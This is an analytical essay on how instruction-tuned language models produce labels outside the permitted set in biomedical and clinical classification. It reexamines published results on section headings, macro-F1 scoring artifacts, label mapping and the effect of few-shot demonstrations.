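In *A Zero-shot and Few-shot Study of Instruction-Finetuned Large Language Models*, Labrak, Rouvier and Dufour tested four models on 13 biomedical and clinical tasks. The sample prompts for Hallmarks of Cancer use single sentences and list the permitted labels twice. They wrote a separate parser for each task and model to recover correct answers from untidy outputs, and reported only the resulting scores, not an invalid rate. The table shows F1 on Hallmarks of Cancer, out of 100.

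| Model | Weights | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | not public | 62.2 | 38.3 |
| Flan-UL2 | 20 billion | 56.4 | 54.9 |
| Tk-Instruct | 3 billion | 50.8 | 25.5 |
| Alpaca | 7 billion | 1.2 | 38.8 |

Flan-UL2 and Tk-Instruct belong to the same design family as T5. Alpaca is a LLaMA 1 model that Stanford researchers trained on 52,000 instructions. For comparison, PubMedBERT, a conventional model trained for the task, scored 82.8.

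The paper attributes Alpaca's score of 1.2 to "hallucinated responses", including the label "evading growth suppressors" across the entire test set. That label was nearly always wrong, but it is one of the ten permitted hallmarks and appears twice in the prompt, so any parser would accept it. If Alpaca gave it for every sentence, its invalid rate was zero.

The five examples helped Alpaca but made ChatGPT and Tk-Instruct much worse. For each test sentence, Labrak, Rouvier and Dufour used the five most similar sentences from the training set as examples. In the sample prompt they published, four of the five have the label "none". If that was common, a model could have learned from the prompt to answer "none" too often, which would lower its score even if every output was valid.

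### Open and closed models

Chen and colleagues' counts of invented answers differ between open and closed models, but size and training probably matter more than whether the weights are public. They compared a single open model, with 13 billion parameters, with much larger closed ones, a difference they acknowledge. Flan-UL2 is also open, and without examples it came within 6 points of ChatGPT. Fine-tuning on 1,108 abstracts also brought LLaMA 2 close to GPT-4 on the cancer corpus, at 0.70 against 0.71.

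Open models matter for hospital notes, which often cannot be sent to an outside company. Labrak, Rouvier and Dufour were not allowed to test ChatGPT on two datasets drawn from clinical records. In one of them, the task is to tell from a discharge summary whether a patient smokes. Flan-UL2, the best of the three open models on this task, was right 22% of the time without examples and 42% with five, compared with 61% for PubMedBERT.

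Both studies tested only models from 2023 or earlier, so neither measured invalid rates for the frontier models of 2026. The closest evidence is that GPT-4 had no failures on the cancer abstracts or ChemProt. When an event does not occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n, which is about 1% for the cancer abstracts and 0.02% for ChemProt. Newer models are much more capable and would probably do at least as well with such short label sets. But the manual check in the 2025 paper did not include LitCovid, where GPT-4 had produced "Telemedicine".

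## Invented section headings in hospital notes

GPT-4's "Telemedicine" was a single case, but language models invent categories hundreds of times when they label the sections of hospital notes. Doctors divide a note into sections such as the patient's history, the physical examination and the plan. A program has to identify which section a sentence belongs to, because "diabetes" under family history does not mean that the patient has it. In *Bridging the Domain Divide*, Karacan, Di Eugenio and Thornton (2026) counted the headings that four instruction-tuned models made up, then replaced each one with a permitted heading. This raised macro F1 by 0.09 to 0.33. Most of the rise probably comes from the way scoring programs compute macro F1, although Karacan and colleagues took it as confirmation that hallucinations are a major source of error.

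### Notes, models and prompt

The study used two sets of notes. MedSecId comes from MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from a US hospital, and has 51 headings. Karacan and colleagues used the 251 of its 401 test notes that had 100 lines or fewer, for a total of 11,528 lines. They created the second set, which has 100 obstetric notes with 5,352 lines. Half concern patients who gave birth vaginally after an earlier caesarean, and half concern those who had another caesarean. A midwifery expert helped choose its 30 headings. For scoring, the team merged "plan" and "impression-and-plan" into "assessment-and-plan", which left 28.

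Karacan and colleagues used greedy decoding with four models whose weights are public: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights. All four models date from 2024, and current models would probably make fewer of these errors.

The prompt contains the whole note with numbered lines, lists the permitted headings and asks for one heading per line. It also includes a sample output of ten numbered lines, with headings such as "imaging" and "chief-complaint". The sample shows the model how permitted headings are written, including the hyphens, so the prompt is not strictly zero-shot. It is nearly zero-shot because the sample, unlike a usual demonstration, includes no medical text.

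### Invalid rates and typical inventions

Karacan and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the percentage of lines whose heading is not on the list. This rate is not a valid measure of hallucination because it also counts format errors.

| Model | MedSecId: invalid lines | MedSecId: distinct invented headings | Obstetrics: invalid lines | Obstetrics: distinct invented headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
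| Mistral 7B | 2,560 (22.21%) | 433 | 944 (17.64%) | 136 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 452 (3.92%) | 89 | 115 (2.15%) | 19 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 497 (4.31%) | 54 | 177 (3.31%) | 23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 404 (3.50%) | 57 | 5 (0.09%) | 4 |

The largest model had the lowest rate on both sets, but size does not fully explain the ranking, since Llama 3.1 8B did better than a Qwen model four times as large. Every model had a lower rate on the obstetric notes. The shorter list of headings may have helped, though the notes also differ.

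Many of the invented headings are plausible subdivisions of permitted ones. Mistral often labelled lines "substance-abuse", which belongs under "social-history". It also used "neurologic", "psychiatric" and "integumentary" (concerning the skin), which are parts of a physical examination or of the list of symptoms a doctor asks about. A search for drug use limited to lines labelled "social-history" would miss the most relevant lines, which Mistral had labelled "substance-abuse".

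The models may have copied other headings from the notes. Llama 3.1 8B used "review / management" as a heading, and one line in the obstetric notes begins with "Review / Management". The correct label for that line was "labs-imaging". If the model copied its heading from that line, it did not invent the heading, but it still used one that was not on the list in the prompt. Copying might also explain why all four models produced "psychosocial-history" on the obstetric notes.

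Fine-tuning makes such answers much rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Kasliwal and Singh (2026), in *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation*, trained three generators to label messages between buyers and sellers on an online marketplace with any of 112 topics. The models gave topics outside the label set for 0.11% to 0.26% of 39,172 test messages, and the largest model had the highest rate. These topics were also plausible, such as "shipping-issue" and "return-issue".

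### Replacing each invented heading

To repair the invented headings, Karacan and colleagues used GPT-4o to match each one to the permitted heading closest in meaning. They sent only the headings, not the notes' text, so no patient information went to an outside company. This also keeps the work small, because Mistral's 2,560 invalid lines on MedSecId contain only 433 different headings. The usual alternative is to compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Karacan and colleagues preferred GPT-4o because they considered it better with ambiguous or very short headings.

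Mapping changes only the invalid lines. For Llama 3.3 70B on the obstetric notes, it could change at most five of the 5,352 lines, yet macro F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.67 while weighted F1 stayed at 0.86. Five lines could in principle have this effect if several sections were only one or two lines long, but a simpler explanation also fits most of the other results.

### Why macro F1 rose

The explanation depends on which classes enter the average. According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.f1_score*, a function in a widely used programming library, the default is to include every label that occurs in either the correct answers or the predictions. An invented heading then becomes a class of its own. No line truly belongs to it, so its F1 is zero. With n permitted headings and k invented ones:

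macro F1 over all headings = n / (n + k) × macro F1 over the permitted headings

Weighted F1 does not have this problem, because an invented heading has no true lines and therefore a weight of zero.

Multiplying the reported macro F1 by (n + k) / n, where n is the number of permitted headings and k the number of invented ones, removes the extra classes from the average without changing any line's heading. For Llama 3.3 70B on the obstetric notes, n is 28 and k is 4, which gives 0.58 × 32/28 = 0.66. The repaired score was 0.67. The table shows this calculation for all four models; it is not in the paper. The calculation assumes that Karacan and colleagues averaged over every heading that occurred, and that these included all the permitted headings.

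| Notes and model | Macro F1 before repair | Calculated without extra classes | Macro F1 after repair | Weighted F1 before | Weighted F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSecId, Mistral 7B | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| MedSecId, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| MedSecId, Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| MedSecId, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
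| Obstetrics, Mistral 7B | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Obstetrics, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Obstetrics, Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Obstetrics, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

In seven of the eight cases, the calculated score is within 0.03 of the repaired one, which is good evidence that the assumption is right. Macro recall, the unweighted average of recall over the classes, also fits. Qwen's macro recall on the obstetric notes was 0.39 before the repair. Multiplying that by 51/28 gives 0.71, which matches the figure after the repair.

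The macro F1 penalty depends on how many different headings the model invents and hardly at all on how often it uses them. On MedSecId, Llama 3.1 8B had fewer invalid lines than Qwen but more distinct invented headings, and its macro F1 fell by a larger factor. Spelling variants count as separate headings, so "Review / management" and "review-and-management", both among Llama 3.1 8B's most frequent inventions on the obstetric notes, add two classes that each score zero.

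Mistral on the obstetric notes is the exception. Its repaired score of 0.37 is well above the calculated 0.23, which rounding in the published figures can raise only to about 0.26. Here the mapping probably improved the scores of some permitted headings. These must have been mostly rare ones, because macro recall nearly doubled, from a calculated 0.23 to 0.45, while the share of all lines given the correct heading rose only from 45% to 47%. Weighted F1, which depends mostly on the long sections, fell from 0.52 to 0.49.

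Karacan and colleagues attribute the wide gap between the two averages to macro F1's sensitivity to hallucinated labels. But this sensitivity also weakens their inference, because if the score falls mainly due to extra zeros in the average, its recovery is weak evidence of how many lines had the wrong heading because of hallucination.

The choice of average also affects the comparison with conventional classifiers. The best of these on the obstetric notes was a biomedical BERT model trained on MedSecId, with a macro F1 of 0.50 and a weighted F1 of 0.66. Before the repair, Qwen scored lower on macro F1, at 0.34, but much higher on weighted F1, at 0.83. Karacan and colleagues conclude that zero-shot models adapt well to a new kind of note once the hallucinated headings are corrected. By weighted F1, however, three of the four zero-shot models outperformed every conventional classifier before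 any correction.

Averaging over a fixed list of classes avoids the problem. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), a study of how the number of examples affects prompted models, averages F1 over the permitted labels only and never counts an unreadable answer as correct. *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (2026), on faults in silicon wafers, likewise specifies that one of its averages covers eight defect classes rather than whichever labels occur. In scikit-learn, the user can do this by passing the permitted labels to the function.

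Published macro F1 scores can also differ because two formulas share the name, as *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) shows. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, and the other averages precision and recall over the classes, then combines the two averages. Switching formulas can change the ranking of classifiers. For Llama 3.1 8B on MedSecId after the repair, the second formula would give about 0.50, so the reported 0.39 must come from the first. The choice does not affect the calculation above, because invented classes lower both versions by the same factor.

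### How many lines the repair corrected

Weighted recall measures the repair more directly. Recall for a heading, multiplied by the number of lines that belong under it, is the number of those lines the model labelled correctly. So when every line has one correct heading, weighted recall is the share of all lines labelled correctly. The last two columns of the next table show the paper's weighted recall. The column before them, again calculated from the published figures, shows invalid lines as a share of all wrong lines before the repair.

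| Notes and model | Invalid lines | Share of all wrong lines | Correct before repair | Correct after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSecId, Mistral 7B | 2,560 | 27% | 17% | 20% |
| MedSecId, Llama 3.1 8B | 452 | 8% | 48% | 49% |
| MedSecId, Qwen 2.5 32B | 497 | 8% | 45% | 46% |
| MedSecId, Llama 3.3 70B | 404 | 9% | 61% | 62% |
| Obstetrics, Mistral 7B | 944 | 32% | 45% | 47% |
| Obstetrics, Llama 3.1 8B | 115 | 7% | 70% | 71% |
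| Obstetrics, Qwen 2.5 32B | 177 | 16% | 79% | 82% |
| Obstetrics, Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | under 1% | 85% | 85% |

Invented headings were a major source of error for Mistral, accounting for about a quarter to a third of the lines it mislabeled, but a minor one for the other three models. On the obstetric notes, for example, Llama 3.3 70B gave about 800 lines the wrong heading, and all but five of those headings were on the list.

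Even for Mistral, the mapping corrected few lines. On the obstetric notes, 17.6% of Mistral's lines were invalid, but the share of correct lines rose by only 2 percentage points, which means that about one repaired line in nine ended up with the right heading. When Mistral had given a permitted heading itself, it was right about 55% of the time, so perhaps it invented headings mostly for lines it would have got wrong anyway. Qwen's gain of 3 points on the same notes is nearly as large as its invalid rate of 3.3%, so GPT-4o must have found the right heading for most of those lines, though rounding makes the exact proportion uncertain.

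GPT-4o's success rate can be low even when it chooses well, because the mapping can correct the wording of a model's answer but not a misjudgement of the section. Karacan and colleagues describe a case in which a model invents "ultrasound" for a line whose correct heading is "review-of-systems", the section for symptoms the doctor asked about. "Imaging" is clearly the closest permitted heading to "ultrasound", but the line still counts as wrong.

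The mapping makes the errors it does not correct harder to find. On MedSecId, it corrected about 350 of Mistral's 2,560 invalid lines. If GPT-4o also replaced the headings on all the others, about 2,200 lines then had a permitted but wrong heading. Before the mapping, a parser could have flagged them all for a person to check. Afterwards, a parser could not tell them from other lines, and they counted as false positives for their new headings. Mistral's weighted precision fell from 0.54 to 0.41.

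### Headings with no clear counterpart

An invented heading's name alone does not always show which permitted heading it matches. "Neurologic" can introduce either the symptoms a patient reports or the findings of an examination. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), which uses a list of 73 headings from clinical notes, describes the same ambiguity for "cardiovascular" and resolves it using the nearest main heading above. *Development and evaluation of an interoperable natural language processing system*, a study of how to find pneumonia in medical records, reports that "impression" in an emergency note can introduce either the doctor's own assessment or the conclusion of an imaging report pasted into the note.

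GPT-4o received only the headings, so it could not tell such cases apart. If it replaced "neurologic" with "physical-examination" everywhere, it would mislabel every line in which the patient was describing symptoms. Giving it the surrounding lines would probably help, but would also send patients' data to an outside company. A hospital could avoid that by running the mapping model on its own computers, or by applying a rule based on the heading above.

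Other invented headings have no counterpart. Llama 3.3 70B used "comments", and Qwen used "basic-information", either of which could cover almost anything in a note. *Semantic Atoms for Scalable Text Analysis in Data Analytics* (2026) reports similar cases from an experiment in which an AI agent devised its own categories, which were then matched to a reference list. Some of its categories combined several reference categories, like "bugs, crashes & performance", and others were too general to match any, like "general criticism & complaints". The study left these unmatched and counted the affected records as errors. In its hardest task, four to eight of the agent's ten to twelve categories had no match.

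A program can leave doubtful cases alone by setting a minimum similarity. *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026), which uses language models to find personal data in web traffic, compares the embedding φ of an invalid label l with that of every label in the permitted set L, and selects the closest:

correct(l) = the label l′ in L with the highest cos(φ(l), φ(l′))

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If the highest value is below a chosen threshold, the program rejects the label and either discards the annotation or asks the model again. A high threshold leaves more outputs invalid, and a low one produces more labels that are permitted but wrong. Kasliwal and Singh's marketplace system also combines the two approaches, mapping frequent invented topics to the nearest permitted one or discarding them.

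In an earlier study, *Generalizable clinical note section identification with large language models*, Zhou and Miller (2024) asked six models to divide 50 discharge summaries into sections of 27 types, and discarded any section whose name did not match the list. Ignoring capitalization when comparing names raised the micro F1 of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 0.02 to 0.13, so many of its rejected names were only format errors. GPT-4's score was 0.77 either way. A rule like this takes almost no computation and is unlikely to change an answer's meaning, so it makes sense to apply it before any mapping by meaning.

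Mapping by meaning works best when the model has understood the text and only worded its answer differently, as Qwen seems to have done on the obstetric notes. It helps much less when the task is too hard for the model. In *CEI*, Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to choose which of eight emotions a speaker felt in 300 short scenes, many involving sarcasm or forced politeness. They note that models often give emotions outside the list despite explicit instructions, and mapped such answers to the eight before scoring. The best model was still right only 25% of the time, against 12.5% for random guessing. The scenes are hard for people too, and the three human annotators often disagreed.

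A person can check the whole mapping when it has only a few dozen headings. Llama 3.3 70B produced 57 invented headings on MedSecId, and a clinician could review these in minutes and mark the ambiguous ones for a closer look at the notes. Manual checking is impractical when the label set has thousands of codes. It is also unnecessary if the program prevents invalid headings during generation, much as *MedSlice*, another system for dividing up clinical notes, used a formal grammar to enforce the structure of its output. A hospital that uses mapping can store the original heading next to its replacement, so that anyone who later doubts a label can see which lines the model first called "neurologic".

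## Why demonstrations bring answers back into the label set

Demonstrations make a model less likely to write an invalid answer, whereas mapping repairs the answer afterward. With medical abstracts and sentences, one example per label, or even a single example in total, removed most of LLaMA 2's invalid outputs. Long and colleagues studied other text classification tasks to find out why, and concluded that demonstrations mainly show a model the label names and the form of the answer, and do little to help it tell the classes apart. If that is right, listing the labels in the prompt should work about as well, and for three of their four models it did. But the prompts in the medical studies already listed the labels and still produced many invalid answers, so a missing list can't be the whole explanation.

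### Splitting the gain in accuracy into three parts

Long and colleagues gave each text to a model with and without five demonstrations and compared the two answers. An answer can fall outside the label set (O), be a format error (F), or be a permitted label that is right (R) or wrong (W). Let n(O→R) be the number of texts whose answer is O without demonstrations and R with them, and let N be the number of texts. The three gains are then:

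Label space gain = [n(O→R) − n(R→O)] / N

Label format gain = [n(F→R) − n(R→F)] / N

Discrimination gain = [n(W→R) − n(R→W)] / N

Together, the formulas cover every way an answer can become or stop being correct, so the three gains add up to the change in accuracy.

The table shows an invented set of 100 medical abstracts. Each row is a group of answers the model gave without demonstrations, and the columns show its answers for the same abstracts with demonstrations.

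| Without demonstrations | Right | Permitted but wrong | Format error | Outside the label set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the label set | 17 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 30 |
| Format error | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Right | 38 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 45 |
| Permitted but wrong | 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 69 | 26 | 1 | 4 | 100 |

The label space gain is (17 − 1)/100, or 16 percentage points. The label format gain is (8 − 1)/100, or 7 points, and the discrimination gain is (6 − 5)/100, or 1 point. These gains add up to the 24-point rise in accuracy, from 45% to 69%. The invalid rate falls by more, from 40% to 5%, because 12 of the newly valid answers are wrong. Permitted but wrong answers increase from 15 to 26.

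If demonstrations both teach the model a label's name and help it understand the abstract, the method's formula credits the whole improvement to label space. The discrimination gain covers only texts that received a permitted label both with and without demonstrations, so it may understate what a model learns about the classes.

Examples removed nearly all of LLaMA 2's invalid answers on single sentences about cancer, but they also reduced the number of correct answers. For this case, these formulas give a discrimination gain of about −6 points or lower.

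### Results for four models

The four instruction-tuned models were ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5), another GPT-3.5 model that the paper calls GPT-3, Mistral 7B, and the 13-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA 2. The nine datasets cover tasks such as classifying the sentiment of film reviews and sorting news stories by topic. One dataset is medical and has 610 test pairs of questions, which the model has to label as equivalent or not. LLaMA 2's safety training prevented it from giving meaningful answers on the two hate speech datasets, so its averages cover the other seven.

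| Average gain, in percentage points | Label space | Label format | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 8.8 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| Mistral | 8.7 | 1.6 | −1.8 |
| LLaMA 2 | 10.8 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

Nearly all of the average gain came from label space and format. Demonstrations also changed many answers that were valid both with and without them, but these changes largely cancelled out. For ChatGPT, 13% of these answers went from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong. Some would probably have changed even without demonstrations, because Long and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which can give different answers to the same prompt.

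Most of Mistral's label space gain comes from one dataset, TREC, which contains questions to be sorted by the type of answer they need, with labels such as "location" and "description and abstract concept". Mistral gained 57 points on TREC and an average of under 3 on the other eight datasets. The prompt without demonstrations asked for the type of question but did not list the types. One model classified a question about which county a Californian city is in as a "Factoid or Exact Answer type of question". This is a reasonable reply, and a person given the same prompt could hardly have guessed the six labels either.

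The medical question pairs were the only dataset where discrimination improved for every model, by between 0.6 and 9.5 points. The exact breakdown of ChatGPT's improvement is doubtful because its three published gains on this dataset add up to 29 points, while its accuracy rose by 42 points. The figures may come from different runs. For GPT-3, the three gains add up to about 15 points, which matches its rise in accuracy.

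### Demonstrations that are wrong, one-sided or similar to the text

If demonstrations work mainly by showing the label names and the answer format, they should keep answers valid even when the demonstrations are labeled incorrectly. Long and colleagues tested this by giving every demonstration an incorrect label. They also varied which texts served as demonstrations. In the next table, the first number in each cell is the increase in the share of valid answers over the prompt without demonstrations, and the second is the discrimination gain, both in percentage points.

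| Five demonstrations | ChatGPT | GPT-3 | Mistral | LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, correct labels | 18.7 / 0.9 | 15.4 / 0.4 | 13.8 / −1.8 | 20.4 / 0.1 |
| Random, wrong labels | 18.3 / 0.4 | 14.2 / −0.5 | 11.2 / −4.1 | 20.1 / −1.2 |
| All from the test text's class | 16.6 / −0.5 | 11.7 / −1.4 | 7.7 / 1.4 | 18.2 / 1.5 |
| None from the test text's class | −15.1 / 1.0 | 6.3 / 3.6 | 0.5 / −3.7 | 13.0 / −11.1 |
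| Most similar to the test text | 19.1 / 4.2 | 15.6 / 4.1 | 15.3 / 2.1 | 20.6 / 0.6 |

Demonstrations with wrong labels increased valid answers almost as much as those with correct labels, except in Mistral, where the increase was moderately smaller. On the medical question pairs, ChatGPT's accuracy rose by 42 points with either correct or wrong labels. Someone who checked only the invalid rate would therefore not notice the mislabelling, but it lowered the discrimination gain for all four models.

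Demonstrations from a single class weakened the effect because they show only one label name. ChatGPT did worst when none of them came from the class of the test text. It then gave fewer valid answers than with no demonstrations, because the prompt never showed the label it needed. This could easily happen with a long medical label set. Five demonstrations with one label each can show at most five of Ohsumed's 23 categories, so a prompt that relied on them alone would leave the model to guess at least 18 names.

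A retrieval program compared embeddings and picked the five training texts closest in meaning to the test text. Choosing demonstrations this way barely changed the number of valid answers but improved discrimination for all four models. This is partly because similar texts tend to belong to the same class, and the models tended to repeat the labels in the demonstrations. When Long and colleagues let the program pick similar texts only from the wrong classes, discrimination was worse than with random texts from those classes.

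This tendency to repeat labels could also explain why Labrak, Rouvier and Dufour got poor results with similar sentences about cancer, many of which may have had the label "none".

### Listing the labels in the prompt

Long and colleagues then replaced the demonstrations with a "detailed instruction". For a task about whether one sentence follows from another, they told the model to assign a label from "entailment" and "non-entailment". The table gives the invalid rate and then the accuracy for each kind of prompt, averaged over the datasets.

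| Prompt | ChatGPT | GPT-3 | Mistral | LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 20.7% / 54.5% | 18.9% / 58.9% | 19.0% / 64.0% | 23.7% / 57.1% |
| With a list of labels | 0.6% / 73.6% | 0.6% / 73.8% | 8.0% / 73.0% | 13.1% / 63.2% |
| With five demonstrations | 2.0% / 72.9% | 3.5% / 73.3% | 5.4% / 73.3% | 3.4% / 73.9% |
| With both | 0.4% / 73.4% | 1.0% / 74.5% | 2.0% / 76.1% | 1.8% / 74.8% |

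With the list alone, 99.4% of the answers from ChatGPT and GPT-3 were valid, though the paper's text gives 100%. These two models were also as accurate with the list as with five demonstrations, and adding demonstrations to the list changed their accuracy by less than a point. So most of their invalid outputs without demonstrations occurred because the prompt asked for one of a fixed set of answers without listing them.

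LLaMA 2 was the exception. With the label list, it still gave 13% invalid answers, and 34% on TREC, even though that list had only six labels. On the medical question pairs, its invalid rate rose from 6% to 7% with the list and its accuracy fell from 63% to 60%, whereas demonstrations brought them to 1% and 78%.

The prompts in the medical studies listed the labels, so a missing specification cannot explain the invalid outputs. Flan-T5 still gave invalid answers for a quarter of the cancer sentences, and Mistral 7B invented or misnamed about a fifth of its section headings. LLaMA 2 failed on over half of the cancer abstracts in the study by Chen and colleagues, who probably used the same 13-billion-parameter chat model as Long and colleagues. That model seems to need examples even when the prompt lists the labels.

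Examples probably add to a list of labels by showing the form of the answer. A text generator continues its prompt. If the prompt contains several texts, each followed by "Label:" and one short name, the most probable continuation after the last "Label:" is another short name of the same kind. This raises M(x), the share of probability on permitted answers. Without examples, an instruction-tuned model is more likely to reply as it would in a conversation. For instance, when asked to classify the sentiment of a film review, one of the models wrote a sentence describing the opinion in the review and never gave a label.

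So prompts without examples can fail in at least two ways. They may leave out the label names, which a list can fix, or they may rely on a model that follows instructions poorly to get the form of the answer right. Stronger models need less help with the form, which would explain why GPT-4 had no failures on the cancer abstracts when the prompt included only a list. The length and difficulty of the label set probably matter too, but Long and colleagues did not test any task with more than six classes.

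### Whether models learn from the demonstrated labels

In an earlier study, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found that wrong labels in demonstrations did surprisingly little harm. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, on 26 datasets, using 16 demonstrations. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones from the label set, performance fell by 0 to 5 points, and by 2.6 on average in classification tasks, so most of the benefit of demonstrations remained.

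They also tested how much of the benefit remains when the demonstrations contain little more than the label set, by pairing random sentences from an unrelated collection with random permitted labels. The MetaICL model kept 95% of its gain in classification. This figure is a maximum rather than a typical result, because its developers had trained MetaICL specifically to use demonstrations. Pairing sentences with labels was also necessary, since labels alone did about as badly as no demonstrations, or worse.

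When Min and colleagues tested random labels, they never let the models write an answer. They compared the probabilities of the permitted labels and took the highest, so no output could be invalid, with or without demonstrations. The benefit they measured must have come entirely from better choices among permitted labels. Long and colleagues suggest that their own findings explain this result, because wrong labels still keep answers valid, but that cannot be the reason when every output was already valid. Random labels therefore seem fairly harmless both because they keep written answers valid and because, in these older models, they preserve most of the improvement in choosing among labels.

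Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, dispute the second part. They repeated the random-label test with LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and Falcon models, and measured how much probability each model gave to the correct label, not just whether it ranked first. Wherever demonstrations with correct labels beat guessing, random labels almost always made the predictions worse. For the largest LLaMA 2 model (70 billion weights), random labels lowered the average log probability of the correct answer on medical question pairs by 0.29. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the correct answer was typically about 25% less probable (e^−0.29 ≈ 0.75).

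They give four reasons why the earlier study found so little effect:

- Accuracy can stay the same while the probabilities change a great deal.
- Random labels do more harm as the number of demonstrations grows, and Min and colleagues mostly used 16.
- Larger models react more strongly, and only one of the earlier models had over 20 billion weights.
- Some of the earlier models were close to guessing on some tasks, which left little room for a decline.

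Kossen and colleagues also built a task that no model could have seen in training. They gave models private messages between two of the authors and asked which of the two wrote each message. Nearly all the models did better than chance, so they must have learned how texts map to labels from the demonstrations. This is strong evidence against the view that demonstrations only show label names and format.

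Kossen and colleagues also compared probabilities instead of reading written answers, so the evidence on validity still stands. A model can learn from how texts are paired with labels and still get most of its valid answers from the label names and the format of the examples. A few mislabelled examples may therefore be enough to stop invalid outputs, but correct labels are worth the expert's time if the answers also have to be right. The order of the examples may also matter, because the models in this study relied more on those nearest the end of the prompt when the examples contradicted each other.

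### When examples failed or made things worse

In *FLARE*, Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025) report that examples greatly increased the number of failures. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to sort 900 texts about elections into six kinds of manipulation, such as conspiracy and trolling. In all three prompts, they asked for a category followed by a brief explanation. They ran each prompt six times per text and counted the text as a failure if the combined result was "Inconclusive".

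| Prompt | Failures out of 900 | Of these, parsing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, no examples | 13 (1.4%) | 0 |
| With two examples per category | 476 (52.9%) | 337 |
| With definitions, guiding questions and one example per category | 44 (4.9%) | 0 |

Madhavan and colleagues report a 38-fold difference between the first two prompts, based on rounded percentages, though the counts give about 37. Most failures were parsing errors, and many of these were probably format errors. For example, the parser rejected "Classification: Conspiracy" because of the extra word at the start. The researchers counted such answers as failures even when the label was right.

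The examples apparently led the model to depart from the requested format. This supports the idea that models copy the form of an answer from examples, since copying a form the parser cannot read would cause these errors. The prompt with definitions and guiding questions also had examples but produced no parsing errors, so examples alone do not cause them. A parser that removed a few common prefixes would have accepted many of the rejected answers.

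Parsing does not explain every failure, because the prompt with two examples per category still had 139 other failures, nearly eleven times the total without examples. Some of these are hard to interpret. The paper defines a failure as a text for which none of the six runs gave a valid answer, but in one of its cases five of the six correctly answered "Discrediting". The label set also had no option for harmless texts. A sentence praising Tennessee for its innovation got the answers "None" and "Not Applicable", which are sensible even though they are hallucinated labels. The Hallmarks of Cancer prompts avoid this problem by permitting "none".

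In one biomedical study, examples helped only slightly or not at all. *Leveraging pre-trained language models for mining microbiome-disease relationships* (Karkera, Acharya and Palaniappan, 2023) tested models on labeling the relation between a microbe and a disease as "positive", "negative", "relate" or "NA". BioGPT and BioMedLM, two models trained on biomedical literature, gave no usable answers with no examples or with two per label. GPT-3 stayed within the four labels but varied the capitalization, and examples raised its F1 only from 0.50 to 0.56.

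BioGPT has 1.5 billion parameters and BioMedLM 2.7 billion, and neither had instruction tuning. LLaMA 1 had none either, yet examples cut its average invalid rate from 47% to 4%, so the lack of tuning alone does not explain why the two biomedical models failed. LLaMA 1's larger size or more varied training text might have made it better at continuing a pattern. BioMedLM did well after Karkera and colleagues fine-tuned it for the task, so it could learn the four labels, but not from a prompt.

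### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer models show the same benefit less consistently, partly because some of them give few invalid answers even without demonstrations. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* tested five models on 200 news stories. The prompt listed the four topics and asked for only the category name. The table shows macro F1.

| Model | No examples | One | Two | Five | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
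| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini gave no unreadable answers with any prompt, and their gains from examples are too small to distinguish from chance. Llama 3.1 8B improved sharply with one example, but with eight it did almost as badly as with none. The paper attributes the initial improvement to the format of the answers, which would fit the older results, although it gives no invalid rate for this model.

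Llama 3.3 70B became less accurate when given examples, even though almost all its answers were valid. Under the paper's original parser, the model had seemed to fail mainly on format, with the share of answers the parser could not read rising from 19.5% without examples to 76% with five. A revised parser reduced these shares to 0% and 2%. It is unclear why, because the original parser, as printed, would accept the answer the paper gives as an example of a failure. That answer is also longer than the models' 20-token limit, so the label at its end should have been cut off. The scores under the revised parser are more useful, but they come from only 200 texts.

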